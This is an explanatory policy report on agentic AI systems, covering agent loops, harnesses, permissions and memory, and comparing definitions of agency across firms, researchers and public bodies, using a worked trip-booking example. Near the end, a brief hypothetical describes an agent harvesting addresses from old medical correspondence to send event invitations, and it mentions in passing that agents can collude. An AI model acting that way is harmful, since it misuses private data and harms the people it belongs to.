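# Agentic AI systems: how they differ from chatbots and why they matter for policy

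## What a chatbot does, and what is added to make an agent

An agentic AI system, or AI agent, is a computer system that takes an objective from a person and chooses and carries out steps towards it with some autonomy. A chatbot answers a person's messages with text and leaves any action to the person. For example, a chatbot can describe the trains to Hamburg, but the person has to buy the ticket, which an agent could do for them.

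The word "agent" is much older than current products. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview from the French data protection authority, applies it to robot vacuum cleaners, video-game characters and Shakey, a 1960s robot. Since late 2024 most people have used the term for systems built around a language model, although public bodies still define it in different ways. Stanford HAI's *What is Agentic AI?*, a university glossary entry, contrasts a chatbot that responds turn by turn with a system that keeps working on a task.

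Chatbots and most current agents run on the same kind of language model. An agent adds tool calls, a harness, a loop, permissions and often some form of memory. These additions matter for policy because they can allow the model's output to take effect without a person acting on it first. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, observes that most policy debate centres on the model, while an agent's behaviour also depends on the software, tools and surroundings that other people configure.

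### How a language model answers a message

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model uses the sequence of numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The reply ends when the model produces an end marker. Developers train the model first on very large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that it tends to respond to a question with an answer rather than a list of similar questions.

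The model does not change when it answers a message, and it retains nothing from one call to the next. The chat program therefore sends the whole conversation again with every new message, together with the developer's instructions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the company's own service this way. The model receives a longer document each time, although the person sees one continuing conversation.

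Suppose that a person in Brussels has a meeting in Hamburg, starting on a Thursday afternoon and ending on Friday at noon. The person gives a chatbot these details and the request "arrange a two-day trip to a meeting for under 400 euros". With nothing but a language model behind it, the chatbot might produce this (all prices in the example are invented):

> You could take an early train on Thursday, changing in Cologne, and return on Friday afternoon. The train will probably cost 70 to 120 euros each way. A mid-range hotel near the main station costs 90 to 130 euros, and meals and local transport should come to about 50 euros. The total is 280 to 420 euros, so booking early should help you stay under 400. I suggest checking current prices before you pay.

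This advice may be sound, but the model has no access to Thursday's fares, so its figures come from patterns in the training text. The person still has to arrange the trip. If the cheap fare is gone, the person finds out on the railway's website and has to tell the chatbot before it can take that into account.

### Tool calls and the harness

A tool call is a structured request by the model that other software executes. The model still produces only text. Developers put a description of each available tool into the prompt, with its name, its purpose and the details it needs, and they train models to write requests in the matching format. A request for train times could look like this:

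```
{"tool": "search_trains",
 "arguments": {"from": "Brussels", "to": "Hamburg",
               "date": "2027-01-14", "arrive_by": "13:30"}}
```

This text does nothing on its own. A separate program has to recognise it as a request, query the railway's system and pass the timetable back to the model as more text. This program, called the harness, is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, returns the results and enforces limits.

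Some tools do one narrow job, such as searching for trains, while others are very general. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose main tool runs any command that a person could type into a computer's command line. Anthropic reports that in late 2024 its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 49% on a test of repairing real software, using only a command-line tool and a text editor. Tools that operate the screen let an agent use websites that offer no direct connection to other programs. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's early browser agent, which took screenshots as input and used the buttons, menus and text fields that people use.

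The meaning of "harness" varies slightly. Anthropic's policy paper applies the word only to the instructions and guardrails, and counts the tools and the environment separately. The company's engineering guide uses the wider sense, and adds that a harness contains guesses about what the model cannot do alone. For example, in one agent for long tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could process, so engineers wrote code that periodically cleared the text. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model they tried, did not have this problem, so the code became useless.

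### The agent loop

One tool call is enough to look up a timetable. A trip takes several, and the right choice for each depends on what the earlier ones returned. The harness therefore runs the model repeatedly, in a cycle that engineers call the agent loop:

```
 1  context = instructions + tool descriptions + saved notes + objective
 2  repeat at most 100 times:
 3      reply = model(context)
 4      context = context + reply
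 5      if reply contains no tool call:
 6          show reply to the person and stop
 7      if permissions allow the tool call:
 8          result = run(tool call)
 9      else:
10          result = "not permitted"
11      context = context + result
12  tell the person that the run hit its limit
```

Line 1 assembles the text the model will receive. Line 2 starts the cycle and caps the number of passes, so that a run that makes no progress eventually ends. Line 3 is the only line that uses the language model; ordinary software does everything else. Line 4 keeps the reply, because the model would otherwise not have it on the next pass. Lines 5 and 6 end the run if the reply contains no tool call, and the reply goes to the person as a finished result or a question. Line 7 checks whether the requested action is allowed and, where the rules require it, asks the person. Line 8 carries out the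 action, while lines 9 and 10 turn a refusal into text. Line 11 adds the outcome to the context, and the next pass begins. If the run reaches the cap first, line 12 reports that.

Many real harnesses accept several tool calls in one reply and run them at the same time. In the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), web search in this style averaged 16.2 tool calls, most of them in parallel. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls before it returns to the user.

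"Reasoning" here means text that the model writes in line 3 before it calls a tool. Line 4 adds this text to the context, so it influences later steps. "Planning" means choosing subgoals and revising them. The model also does this in line 3, typically on the first pass and again after a surprising result. The loop needs no separate planning component, although Codex gives its model a tool for recording the current plan, which helps a person follow the work.

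The pattern of alternating reasoning and action goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* adds writing in language to the actions an agent can take. This writing, called a "thought", has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation, but it adds text for the next step to use. Yao and colleagues did not retrain their main model but put one to six worked examples in its prompt. When checking factual claims against Wikipedia, the model scored 60.9% with reasoning and action combined, compared with 56.3% for reasoning without look-ups. On questions that required facts from several articles, the combination scored 27.4%, compared with 29.4% for reasoning alone, and some runs got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

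*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed this explanation. It attributed the method's success in sequential tasks to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and found that trivial changes to the examples disrupted that success. This is a serious objection to using prompting to produce agents, but a weaker one to the loop itself, which developers kept using as they changed how they prepared models for it.

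Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts whole tasks many times and becomes more likely to repeat the sequences of steps that scored well. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, tried this on trip planning with a budget and other constraints. A small model met every constraint on 0.1% of test trips before training, on 19.7% after imitating successful examples, and on 62.8% after reinforcement learning.

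### Memory beyond one conversation

The context grows with every pass, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Harnesses deal with this by compaction. When the text exceeds a threshold, the harness replaces it with a summary and continues the run from there. Summarizing always loses some information, so the agent's performance depends heavily on what the summary keeps. On a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much compaction it could use, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up. Anthropic attributes the difference to better choices about what to remember, but Opus 4.6 was also the stronger model in general, and the comparison does not show how much each factor contributed.

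Compaction helps within one run. Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026) warns developers that when a session closes, an agent loses everything it learned unless someone has added lasting memory. Lasting memory is usually stored in files or a database outside the model. The harness loads saved notes into the context at the start (line 1 of the loop), or gives the model tools for reading and writing them. The network itself does not change. For example, the memory might hold the note "prefers trains to planes", which would then apply to a trip months later.

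The same storage can help during a very long task, if the notes are good. Anthropic had its models play a Pokémon game and gave them a folder for notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files, including two nearly identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Claude Opus 4.6 had ten files organized into folders, including a list of lessons from its failures, and had won three of the game's badges.

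### Permissions

Permissions are what a system is technically able and allowed to use, such as files, accounts and money. In Anthropic's products, the user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user can let the system read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. For longer jobs, Anthropic's coding agent can present the whole plan for approval at the start, because people who face dozens of requests sometimes stop reading them.

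Codex both tells the model its limits and enforces them. Its harness adds a message to the context describing which folders the model may write to and when it should ask for permission. It also runs commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts access to files and the network. Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits, so an agent that cannot access a protected folder may still have unrestricted use of an email account.

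The design of the tools also affects what the harness can check. A general command-line tool gives the harness a string of characters, and a command that lists files looks much like one that deletes them. A dedicated tool for buying tickets gives it a price, a date and a seller, so the harness can compare the price with a limit before the purchase. Anthropic recommends dedicated tools, with user confirmation, for actions that are hard to reverse.

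### The same trip with an agent

The person from Brussels now gives the same request to an agent with access to a calendar, travel and hotel sites, and a payment card. The agent may read and search freely but needs approval for bookings and payments. Its context includes the saved note about trains.

| Step | Text before the action | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out where and when the meeting is. | Read calendar | Hamburg, Thursday 14:00 to Friday 12:00 |
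| 2 | Plan: train there, one night, train back. Keep 50 euros for meals and local transport. | Search trains | Out for 89 euros, arriving 13:05; back for 79 euros |
| 3 | That leaves 182 euros for a room. | Search hotels | Room near the venue, 118 euros, free cancellation |
| 4 | Total 336 euros. Take the room first, since cancelling it is free. | Book room, after approval | Hotel confirms. **First change in the world** |
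| 5 | Next, the outbound train. | Buy ticket, after approval | **Failure**: the 89-euro fare has sold out, and a seat now costs 209 euros |
| 6 | At 209 euros the total would be 456. New plan: any other way to arrive by 13:30. | Search trains, coaches and flights | No cheaper train or coach in time; a flight for 134 euros |
| 7 | Total 381 euros. Mention the preference for trains when asking for approval. | Buy flight and return train, after approval | Two tickets |
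| 8 | Put the times where the person will see them. | Add to calendar | Entries saved |

A final message without a tool call lists the bookings, explains the change from train to plane, and ends the loop.

Steps 1 to 3 only gather information, and a mistake in them would have wasted a little time. Step 4 changes the hotel's records and commits the person to a booking. From then on, a run that stops early can leave the task half done. If this run had stopped at step 5, the person would have had a room in Hamburg but no way of getting there. The trip-planning agents of Wu and colleagues use six tools to look things up and then write an itinerary, so they never make a booking.

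At step 6 the agent could also have stopped to ask the person a question. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that is filing travel expenses when the company's system flags a hotel bill as too high. The agent doesn't have the spending rules, so it asks whether to fetch them before trying again. In the Hamburg case, the budget and arrival time were enough to narrow the search, and the approval at step 7 gave the person a chance to object to flying.

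Much of what reinforcement learning adds seems to be this kind of recovery. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a small model before and after such training by placing both versions in identical situations. In a programming task, the trained version chose the better next step in only 46.8% of cases, but this rose to 67.3% when the researchers inserted an error just before that step. The pattern was similar in a simple navigation game. The gains also shrank, and in some tasks reversed, when the limit on the number of steps was tight, as one would expect if they come from repairing mistakes. It is uncertain whether the much larger models in commercial agents behave the same way.

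### Subagents and the Model Context Protocol

An agent can pass part of its work to subagents. The main model makes a tool call that starts another agent loop, with its own objective and an empty context, and receives only the result. One subagent could compare trains while another compares hotels, and the main context would not fill up with timetables. Anthropic measured a 2.8% gain over the best single-agent runs on its web-search test when Claude Opus 4.6 could start subagents. With subagents, however, a person can no longer follow the work as one sequence of steps.

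Connecting agents to outside services used to require separate code for each combination of agent and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared format for these connections. A service runs an MCP server that lists its tools, and any compatible harness can read the list and send a request with the tool's name and arguments. Anthropic released the protocol as open source in November 2024 and later donated it to a foundation (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025, found that 20 supported MCP.

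In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That number includes automated installations, so it is a better measure of the protocol's spread among developers than of how many people use it. The version they released that month lets a service pause a request to ask for a missing detail or a confirmation. The database company Supabase plans to use this feature before a query deletes data.

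### Why one product can be both

The loop also shows why a single product can work as either a chatbot or an agent. If the model's first reply contains no tool call, the run ends at line 6 after one pass and the person gets an ordinary chatbot answer, but if it contains one, the product starts working as an agent. "What does a trip to Hamburg usually cost?" and "Book me a trip to Hamburg" can go to the same model with the same tools. Some products make the person choose a mode first, and others select one automatically.

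ChatGPT went from chatbot to agent in stages. According to Darous, the November 2022 version was a language model alone. Web browsing came in March 2023, memory in February 2024 and support for MCP in June 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described a version that combined multi-step research with a browser it could operate, a command line and access to services such as Google Drive. By then, even answering a question could involve tools. OpenAI (2025) reported that its models o3 and o4-mini searched the web and ran code while reasoning.

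Staufer and colleagues see a governance problem in this range. A person typing into a familiar chat window may not expect a request to set off actions on other people's websites, although ChatGPT's agent does ask for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout.

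## How agentic systems are defined, and the cases that test the definitions

If one product can answer a question as a chatbot and book a trip as an agent, a rule about agents has to specify what it covers. Firms, researchers and public bodies disagree about what counts as an agent. *Lost in Definition*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared how leading firms describe AI agents on seven features, including memory, planning and the use of a language model. Autonomy was the only feature the firms agreed on, but they differed on what counts as autonomous. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots from their definitions, while the consultancy McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a chatbot for a sonnet has already used a rudimentary agent.

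CSIS warns that a government buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" may receive a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than the buyer realised, because both fit that description. According to *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025), researchers already used the word in many senses before language models arrived, and their arrival made it a label for a spectrum of systems.

### The older notion of an agent

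*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from computer science. The broadest comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors ...". An effector is a part that changes the surroundings, such as a motor or a switch. A thermostat qualifies because it measures the temperature and switches the heating. This breadth suited a textbook because, as Benthall and Clark (2025) point out in *Validity Is What You Need*, the idea of an agent let Russell and Norvig treat many kinds of AI under one theme.

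Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed a definition in 1997 to separate agents from ordinary programs. It requires a system to act over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails because printing a payslip does not change the figures it reads next. A thermostat still passes, if holding a set temperature counts as an agenda, because it warms the room and then measures the new temperature.

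A law that used either definition would cover central heating thermostats. Some authorities avoid this by naming the technology. Darous quotes the Spanish data protection authority as saying that an AI agent "uses language models to achieve objectives". This definition excludes thermostats, but also self-driving cars and any future agent that doesn't use language models.

Another way to define agentic systems is to require more than independence. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its members on economic policy, compared existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (OECD, 2026). According to a trade-press account, PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the paper separates autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement. Agency also requires independent goal formulation, long-term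 reasoning and strategic adaptation, so a thermostat has autonomy but not agency. Read strictly, this definition excludes too much, including the agent that booked the trip to Hamburg, because it took its objective from a person and formed only the subgoals.

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. Benthall and Clark note that some writing on AI governance also uses the word in this sense. The legal definition makes clear that the purpose belongs to someone else, which the textbook definition does not. However, calling software an agent does not by itself give it an agent's legal duties.

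### Definitions by degree

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They identify four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
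- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types queries, reads papers, looks through bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, so the person no longer specifies which papers are relevant and may not be able to. A factory robot can run for a long time without an operator, but Chan and colleagues do not consider it to have agency, because it acts only inside the factory and affects only the product it is making. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), the first edition of the survey mentioned earlier, traced the new risks of agents to the same four characteristics.

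*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, also treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It defines the term as the extent to which a system can adapt to reach complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. The definition has four components. Goal complexity covers how hard the goals would be for a human and how wide their range is. Environmental complexity rises with the number of domains, parties and tools involved, so a program that plays any board game expertly rates above one that plays only chess. Adaptability is the ability to handle unexpected circumstances. Independent execution is the extent to which the system reliably reaches its goals with limited human intervention.

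Shavit and colleagues saw no clear line between agents and systems such as GPT-4. They distinguished agenticness from consciousness, having a body and performance on a particular task, but their scale still measures what a system can achieve. An agent with a payment card and poor judgement would rate low on the scale because it seldom reaches its goals. It would rate high on directness of impact, which is more informative for a regulator worried about damage.

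Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to affect the environment, and it depends both on how much the system can change and on how consequential the setting is. Goal complexity rises as a system has to break an objective into subgoals and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks and domains in which it works. They rate four systems:

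| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The chatbot scores above zero on every dimension, including a 2 for efficacy because its answers can influence what people think and decide. The model with tools is only one step higher on three of the four dimensions. The ratings describe the whole system, so new tools or a new setting can change them even if the model stays the same.

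The efficacy scale sorts environments into simulated ones, "mediated" ones where a human turns the output into an effect, and physical ones where the system handles tangible objects. A bank transfer made by software fits none of these well, because it is real but needs no human and moves no object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the Claude system mainly in the mediated group, but note that it can also act more directly through calls to other software. They present the scale as a first guide that needs refinement.

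### Definitions with a threshold

Anthropic's advice to developers, published in December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents by what determines the steps. In a workflow, models and tools run in an order that programmers have written into code, while in an agent, the model directs the process and decides which tools to use. If an insurer's program always sends a claim to one model call for sorting, then to another for a decision, and then emails the result, it is a workflow, however capable the models are.

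The distinction matters for oversight because a tester can list a workflow's possible sequences of steps in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that systems that only execute predefined workflows may require minimal oversight. That seems insufficient for the insurer's program, which makes unpredictable decisions within a predictable sequence. Many business products also combine workflows and agents. Thirteen of the 30 products in the survey by Staufer and colleagues are enterprise platforms, which typically let customers assemble a workflow and place agents inside some of its steps. Whether such a system is an agent depends on whether one looks at the whole process or at one step.

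Singapore published a governance framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026. Its working definition of agentic AI is systems that use AI agents to plan across multiple steps towards specified objectives (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). The framework acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but describes agents as usually having "some degree of independent planning and action taking", such as searching the web or creating files, over several steps towards a goal set by the user.

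The first example is contentious. Darous quotes an article from Inria, the French national research institute for computing, that characterises agentic AI by "autonomy in action (rather than merely access to information)". A system that only searches could therefore count as an agent under Singapore's definition but not under the Inria article's.

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues needed criteria that annotators could apply to real products. They took ideas from Chan, from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and from a five-level scale of autonomy, and required a system to meet all four of these:

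- **Autonomy:** it operates with minimal oversight and performs most tasks independently, though it may still need a person's input for critical decisions.
- **Goal complexity:** it pursues high-level objectives by breaking them into subgoals. In practice, it must reliably manage at least three autonomous tool calls and accept a task without step-by-step instructions.
- **Environmental interaction:** it can change its surroundings directly. In practice, it must have write access to a computer and be able to choose its tools.
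- **Generality:** it handles underspecified instructions and adapts to new but related tasks.

A threshold of three tool calls is low, since the Hamburg agent made three before it changed anything. Write access distinguishes agents from chatbots more clearly. Staufer and colleagues separate browser agents from chatbots that can search the web, because those chatbots mainly retrieve and summarise information.

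To be included in the Index, a product had to meet other conditions besides the agency criteria. It had to be significant, which meant having enough public interest (such as 10,000 searches), a developer worth at least a billion dollars, or a developer on one of several lists of significant AI firms. It also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering, and suited to general tasks. These conditions reduced 95 candidates to 30. The general-task requirement excluded coding-only tools such as GitHub Copilot, but Claude Code qualified because it can do other kinds of work by writing code. An agent's absence from the Index therefore does not mean that the researchers considered it a chatbot.

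### One agent or several?

Several public bodies now use "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" for a group of them. The OECD's summary of *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that senses and affects its surroundings somewhat independently, uses tools where they help it reach a specific goal, and adapts when its inputs change. Agentic AI "generally refers to systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents" that divide up tasks, collaborate over extended periods and work in less predictable settings with minimal supervision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes the same distinction, saying that agentic AI "goes further by coordinating multiple agents" (quoted by Darous).

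There are reasons to reserve a term for groups of agents. The study of multi-agent systems is decades older than language models, and agents that interact can fail in ways a single agent would not, such as by colluding or co-ordinating poorly. Someone who oversees a group also has to know which agent gave which instruction, which is not an issue with a single agent. The OECD argues that the value of agentic AI lies partly in how agents interact with one another, with people and with institutions. Inria (2026) lists orchestrated collaboration between agents among the features common to the definitions it reviews.

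In *Mind the Gap*, a survey of definitions, the postgraduate researchers Osmond and Jego (2026) call it a category error to define agentic AI as a multi-agent system. On their account, a system is agentic if it runs in a loop and can use external tools. One model with write access to a live database can do a great deal of damage, whereas several models that only exchange messages may affect nothing outside the conversation. Osmond and Jego are criticising the EDPS and a European Commission report that defines agentic AI as "a multi-agent system", but their objection applies equally to the OECD's wording.

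Benthall and Clark reach a similar conclusion from software design. When developers split a problem among several "agents", they are often working around the limits of a single model call, much as programmers divide a long program into subroutines. Splitting the problem may improve performance or make the software easier to maintain, but it does not by itself change who is responsible or how goal-oriented the system is.

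The second view is stronger for a legal definition. A harness can start subagents for one request and handle the next in a single loop, so under the first view the same product would be agentic for only some requests. The number of loops also doesn't change the harm to someone whose file is deleted.

The OECD's usage is easier to defend as a description of how people write, but the institutions are not consistent. Darous reports that the Commission, in its own guidance, says only that people "sometimes" use "agentic AI" for configurations with several agents, while the Spanish authority speaks of "one or more agents". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) draws on both the EDPS and the Commission and describes an AI agent as carrying out sequences of actions across connected tools, with less human involvement in the intermediate steps. The term "multi-agent system" is already available for cases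 where the number of agents matters.

### Degree or structure?

Osmond and Jego also reject the idea that agency is a scale. They examined eleven texts, including the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, guidance from New South Wales and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. Their text from Singapore's government was a general AI framework from 2020, not the agentic AI framework of January 2026. The AI Act refers to "varying levels of autonomy", and NIST describes arrangements that range from fully autonomous to fully manual. They argue that this wording puts a conversational model and a system that calls outside software on one spectrum, separated only by how closely a person is involved.

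In their view, a model gains agency when a programmer puts it in an agent loop. Without the loop, even a highly capable model cannot act. They contrast a huge, state-of-the-art model that only generates text, which has "zero agency", with a small, older model in a loop that can write to a database. They criticize the G7, a group of large advanced economies, for focusing on "the most advanced" models, because a model's capability does not determine what it can act on.

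This definition is easier to apply because an inspector can check whether the code contains a loop and which tools and permissions the system has, whereas people can disagree about what counts as "limited supervision". But systems with the same structure can carry very different risks. In the loop shown earlier, raising the maximum from two passes to 100, or changing payments from "needs approval" to "always allow", greatly increases what can go wrong without changing the structure. Many chatbots also run a loop whenever they search the web, so a purely structural test would put them in the same class as an agent with access to a company's bank account.

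Osmond and Jego themselves treat agency as a matter of degree. They call the small model in their example "highly agentic", and their proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention once objectives are set". The definition also describes the system as perceiving and planning, although they criticise public bodies for using such language.

They are partly right about New South Wales, which describes agents as learning continuously even though saved notes leave the network itself unchanged. But they also claim that such a system "has not changed at all", when an agent with six months of saved notes may act differently from the one a regulator tested.

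The two views can be combined. Lawmakers could use the loop to decide which systems a law covers, and use degrees of impact, independence and planning to decide how much it requires of them. Shavit and colleagues were right that their dimensions have no natural boundary, but lawmakers often have to set a cutoff anyway.

### Six systems that test the definitions

The table applies six of these tests to six invented systems. The answers are interpretations of each test's wording, not rulings by the bodies concerned. The first test is Russell and Norvig's. The second gives a rough degree of agency based on Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. The others are Anthropic's distinction, Singapore's list of features, the 2025 Index's agency criteria, and the OECD's use of "agentic AI" to mean systems of several agents.

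| System | Senses and acts | Degree of agency | Model directs the steps | Singapore's features | Index's agency criteria | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Low | No | No | No | No |
| Chatbot with web search | Yes | Low to medium | Yes, if it decides what to search | Yes, if it plans several searches | No | No |
| Insurer's fixed workflow, with model steps | Yes | Low to medium | No | Probably not | No | Only if each step counts as an agent |
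| Research assistant that only reads | Yes | Medium | Yes | Yes | No: no write access | Only with subagents |
| Coding agent that edits files and runs tests | Yes | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with subagents |
| Trading program with fixed rules and no language model | Yes | Medium | No | Probably not | No | No |

Only the oldest definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. A law that used that definition would need a long list of exemptions, which would largely determine what the law covers.

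The coding agent passes every test except the last, the number of agents, so it is the clearest argument against defining agentic AI by that number. If a law used that definition, a developer could avoid its obligations by removing the subagents while keeping the system's access to files.

The definitions disagree most about the research assistant. It chooses its own searches over many steps and closely resembles the literature-review system that Chan and colleagues use to illustrate increasing agency. Singapore's wording includes it, but the Index's excludes it because it has no write access. A law based on write access would focus on systems that can delete, send or buy. It would miss a read-only system that misleads its user or leaks private information through the search terms it sends to other websites. A law based on Singapore's wording would cover both cases, along with a large share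 of ordinary chatbots.

The insurer's workflow and the trading program raise the opposite problem. Both can affect people's money without anyone approving each decision, yet most of the narrower definitions exclude them because programmers fixed the steps. This is reasonable if the law is meant to deal with sequences of actions that nobody foresaw. If it is meant to protect people from automated decisions, the exclusion is arbitrary and gives the insurer a reason to keep the steps fixed whether or not that serves customers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the harms they discuss also arise from this kind of automated decision-making.

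A law based on degrees could include all six systems and impose few requirements on most of them, but the degrees would be hard to measure. Assessors would have to decide how much underspecification offsets a lack of direct impact, and two of them could disagree about the same product. A new tool might also require a new assessment. The Index's thresholds avoid most of these disputes, but a regulator could not simply copy them, because a firm could stay below them by, for example, making its product pause for confirmation after every second tool call.

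### Does an agent really pursue an objective?

According to PPC Land, all 18 sources that the OECD compared refer to objectives. The word can suggest more than it should, namely that a system has desires and intentions as a person does. The more careful definitions avoid this implication. Chan and colleagues write that a goal-directed system acts "as if" someone had designed or trained it for an objective. Shavit and colleagues assume that such a system "can be modeled as having goals". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account does not require humanlike mental states, since a robot can cross a room without humanlike beliefs about it.

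Chan and colleagues call the philosopher Daniel Dennett's analysis of when to attribute agency one of the most popular. One can predict a system's behaviour from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational being with beliefs and desires. Dennett called the third the intentional stance. For example, a chess program's opponent can't follow its calculations by hand but can predict that it will try to save its queen. For Dennett, if such predictions work reliably, there is no further fact about whether the system "really" has the goal.

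The stance is useful for the Hamburg agent. When the cheap fare sold out, an observer who knew the agent's objective could have predicted that it would look for another way to arrive by 13:30. Reading the harness's code would not have revealed this. The stance also works for a thermostat, but it adds nothing there, because "it wants the room at 20 degrees" is no more informative than the rule that switches the heating.

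An obvious worry is that one can find a goal to fit any behaviour. Benthall and Clark make the point with the Bellman equation, a standard formula for a system that maximises reward over time:

```
V(x) = max over a of { F(x, a) + β · V(T(x, a)) }
```

Here *x* is the current situation, *a* an available action, *F* the immediate reward and *T* the situation that follows. The factor *β*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and *V* is the most reward obtainable from a situation onwards. They note that the equation can be satisfied in many trivial ways. If *F* is zero everywhere, for example, then *V* is also zero everywhere, every action achieves the maximum, and a system that acts at random is optimal. They add that ordinary chatbots, which developers train to win users' approval, are already agents by this standard. Defining an agent as something that maximises a quantity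 therefore does not distinguish agents from anything else.

A useful test of goal-directedness has to specify the goal first. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) gave models an explicit goal and measured how fully the models used their abilities to reach it. They tested the relevant abilities in separate subtasks, used the results to estimate how well each model could do on the whole task, and compared that estimate with its actual performance. The tasks required models to gather information, apply cognitive effort and carry out a plan. Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed, and motivational prompts made only a moderate difference. The method separates goal-directedness from skill, because a weak model that fully used its abilities would score well. It measures only behaviour, so it does not show whether anything inside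 the model resembles a wish.

Some researchers think this vocabulary is harmful even when people use it loosely. Osmond and Jego cite the EDPS's warning that agentic AI might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data" and the Commission's description of reasoning as making "judgment calls". They argue that such phrases lead regulators to govern deliberation that does not exist and to neglect the permissions that developers set. Staufer and colleagues also warn that words such as "pursue" and "choose" can mislead, though they use them as shorthand for computational processes. Critics discussed by Chan and colleagues go further and call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build and run the systems.

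Chan and colleagues agree with these critics about the dangers but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who rule out machine agency in principle will fail to notice when they are giving up their own agency. They also insist that attributing agency to a system does not move moral responsibility away from humans.

The EDPS example suggests that the two kinds of description serve different purposes. Suppose a user asks an agent to fill seats at an event and gives it access to a mailbox. The agent may take addresses from old medical correspondence and send invitations to them. As Osmond and Jego say, the agent needs no desire to do this, and better access controls would have prevented it. But knowing the objective allows a developer to foresee that the addresses would be useful to the system, and so to block access in time.

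### A working definition

The rest of this report uses the opening definition, in which an agent, or agentic system, takes an objective from a person and chooses and carries out steps towards it with some autonomy. "Objective" means the outcome the person asked for and doesn't imply that the system has desires or awareness. A system with only one agent still counts as agentic.

A coding agent and a research assistant that only reads both meet this definition, although they differ greatly in what they can change. A chatbot that makes one look-up before answering is a borderline case, and it becomes an agent when it plans and revises a series of searches. Thermostats, fixed workflows and trading programs with fixed rules do not meet the definition, because programmers chose their steps in advance, but they can still do harm. An agent that handles one step of a fixed workflow is still an agent.

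## Autonomy: its levels, and how much of it people grant

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving its steps. Under the working definition, an agent needs only some autonomy, and agents differ widely in how much they have. Autonomy is easy to confuse with the system's permissions or with its capability, meaning what it can do, such as repairing a certain kind of software fault.

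### Capability, permissions and autonomy

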